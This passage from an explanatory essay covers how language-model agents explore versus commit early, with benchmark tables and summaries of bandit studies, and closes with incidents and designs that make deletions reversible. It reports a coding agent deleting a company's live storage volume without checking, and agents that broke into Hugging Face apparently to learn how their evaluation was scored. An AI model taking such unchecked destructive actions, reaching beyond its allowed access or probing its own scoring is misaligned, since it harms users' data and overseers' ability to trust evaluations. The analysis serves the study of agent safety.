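| Tree | 36 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
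| Tree | 60 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Logic puzzle | 36 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Logic puzzle | 48 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The program for the curve, only a few lines long, makes the first 80% of its queries across the whole range and the rest near the best point it has found. In failed runs of one of the smaller models, JafariRaviz and colleagues found that the model made most of its queries around the first decent hill. In the tree, it followed a branch to the end regardless of how good the branch was.

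They also tested two models over a wider range of budgets. As the number of queries increased, the models' scores rose much more slowly than those of the simple programs. This is the closest result here to the human comparison between one choice and six, and it suggests that the models made poor use of a longer horizon. But it doesn't measure exploration directly, because a model might have explored more and still missed the peak.

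JafariRaviz and colleagues found further evidence by replacing one run of 48 queries with four separate runs of 12 and keeping the best result. A single run could have included all the same queries, so an ideal agent would gain nothing from the split. But GPT-5's score on the tree rose from 0.63 to 0.94, and the smaller GPT-5 nano's score on the curve rose from 0.31 to 0.74. On the logic puzzle, though, GPT-5 did slightly worse with four runs.

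Splitting one long run into several short ones can help because each fresh start gives the model another chance to begin somewhere better. Suppose a run of 48 queries succeeds 30% of the time and a run of 12 succeeds 15% of the time. The probability that at least one of four short runs succeeds is then 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48%. Replacing the full record with a periodic summary also helped the one model tested this way, perhaps because the summary showed what the model hadn't explored.

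These results are limited because GPT-5 ran with its reasoning set to a minimum and developers have released stronger models since. But more reasoning didn't reliably help the smaller models. GPT-5 mini did worse with more reasoning on the curve and the tree.

Early commitment also appears when the options are other AI agents. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a language-model agent chose 50 times in a row which of two peers, one better than the other, should do a job. Over 30 runs, the agents mostly picked one peer within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and often it was the worse one. A standard upper confidence bound rule usually found the better peer. Trying each peer a few more times would have used only a small share of the 50 rounds.

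Instructions and reasoning can change how models explore. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found that models often committed early to a worse lever when the prompt gave them only a general goal. Telling them to explore helped, but they still had trouble when the success rates were close. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) measured directed and random exploration separately, as psychologists do with people. Models that reasoned before answering showed as much directed exploration as people when the payoffs stayed the same. When the payoffs changed over time, the models explored less effectively than people did.

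Training on bandit problems helps too. The trained models in *When Greedy Wins* (2025) also did well on tasks six times as long as their training tasks. But the paper questions whether low average regret shows that a model has learned to explore. In an invented example, two levers differ by 0.2 in success rate and 50 pulls remain. A model that commits almost at once and is right 90% of the time has an average regret of about 1. A model that spends 10 pulls on the worse lever and then always commits to the better one has a regret of 2. The first model has lower average regret, although in one run out of ten it uses the worse lever to the end.

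Older results were worse. In *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025), almost all models explored no better than a program that acted at random. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) tested exploration and exploitation separately. The models were worse than a simple linear regression at picking the best action from past data, but they were useful for suggesting which actions to try when there were very many to choose from.

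The only actions a model can't undo in these tasks are using up a query or a turn, so a model could do well on all of them and still delete a file without checking what depends on it. The office tests that count unauthorised changes come closer to measuring this danger, but they measure what the agent changed, so they can't distinguish an agent that checked and misjudged the risk from one that never checked.

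### What incidents can and can't show

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted a storage volume that held live data belonging to the company PocketOS. The information comes from three parties, each of which supports a different part of the story.

The company's founder described the deletion and its effects on the business. The founder could observe both directly, but not what led the agent to act.

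The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed how far the deletion would reach and hadn't tested the guess. This is weak evidence of its reasoning, because a language model asked why it did something can write a plausible explanation from the record of the session, whether or not that explanation matches what produced the action.

The provider that hosted the data described its system and how it had changed the way deletions work. The company reportedly recovered its data after a deletion that had looked irreversible.

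If the agent's explanation is accurate, the mistake had little to do with exploration. The agent could have checked what the volume contained without deleting anything, and the value of checking didn't depend on future repetitions. If a deletion has a 1% chance of destroying data worth 1,000 hours of work, a conclusive check is worth up to 10 hours, even when N = 1.

Other incidents look more like a search for information. In August 2026, the AI evaluation organisation METR reported that agents which had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their evaluation was scored.

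Incidents like these show that a kind of failure is possible, but not how often it happens. Nobody has counted the deletions that agents carried out correctly in the same month, and harmless deletions rarely make the news, so a list of incidents consists almost entirely of failures. The robots' record had the opposite bias, since only survivors kept it and it therefore contained no fatal accidents. Incidents also lack a comparison group. Human engineers delete live data by mistake too, and a single case can't show whether an agent is more or less likely to do so. Neither case proves that an agent considered how many repetitions were left, or even had that information.

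### Making an action reversible

After the PocketOS deletion, the provider made such deletions reversible for 48 hours. Designers can therefore sometimes choose to make an action reversible, which protects against careless people as well as careless agents.

In the invented example with a trap, the agent should never probe when the chance of a trap is 20%. If an undo function sometimes rescued a trapped agent, the rescued agent would lose one repetition and could then return to the known plan.

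| Chance that the undo works | Break-even horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | none |
| 60% | 22 |
| 75% | 9 |
| 90% | 6 |
| 100% | 5 |

The probe is worthwhile only if the undo works more than 52% of the time and the task is long enough. Above that threshold, a more reliable undo makes the probe worthwhile in shorter tasks, even if the agent gets no better at judging danger.

A 48-hour limit works only if somebody notices the mistake within 48 hours. Someone will probably notice in time if a program reads the deleted data every morning, but if the data are needed only for a monthly invoice, the deletion may be permanent before anyone misses them. The limit also has to cover the backups, because a volume can't be restored if the same command has permanently erased every copy.
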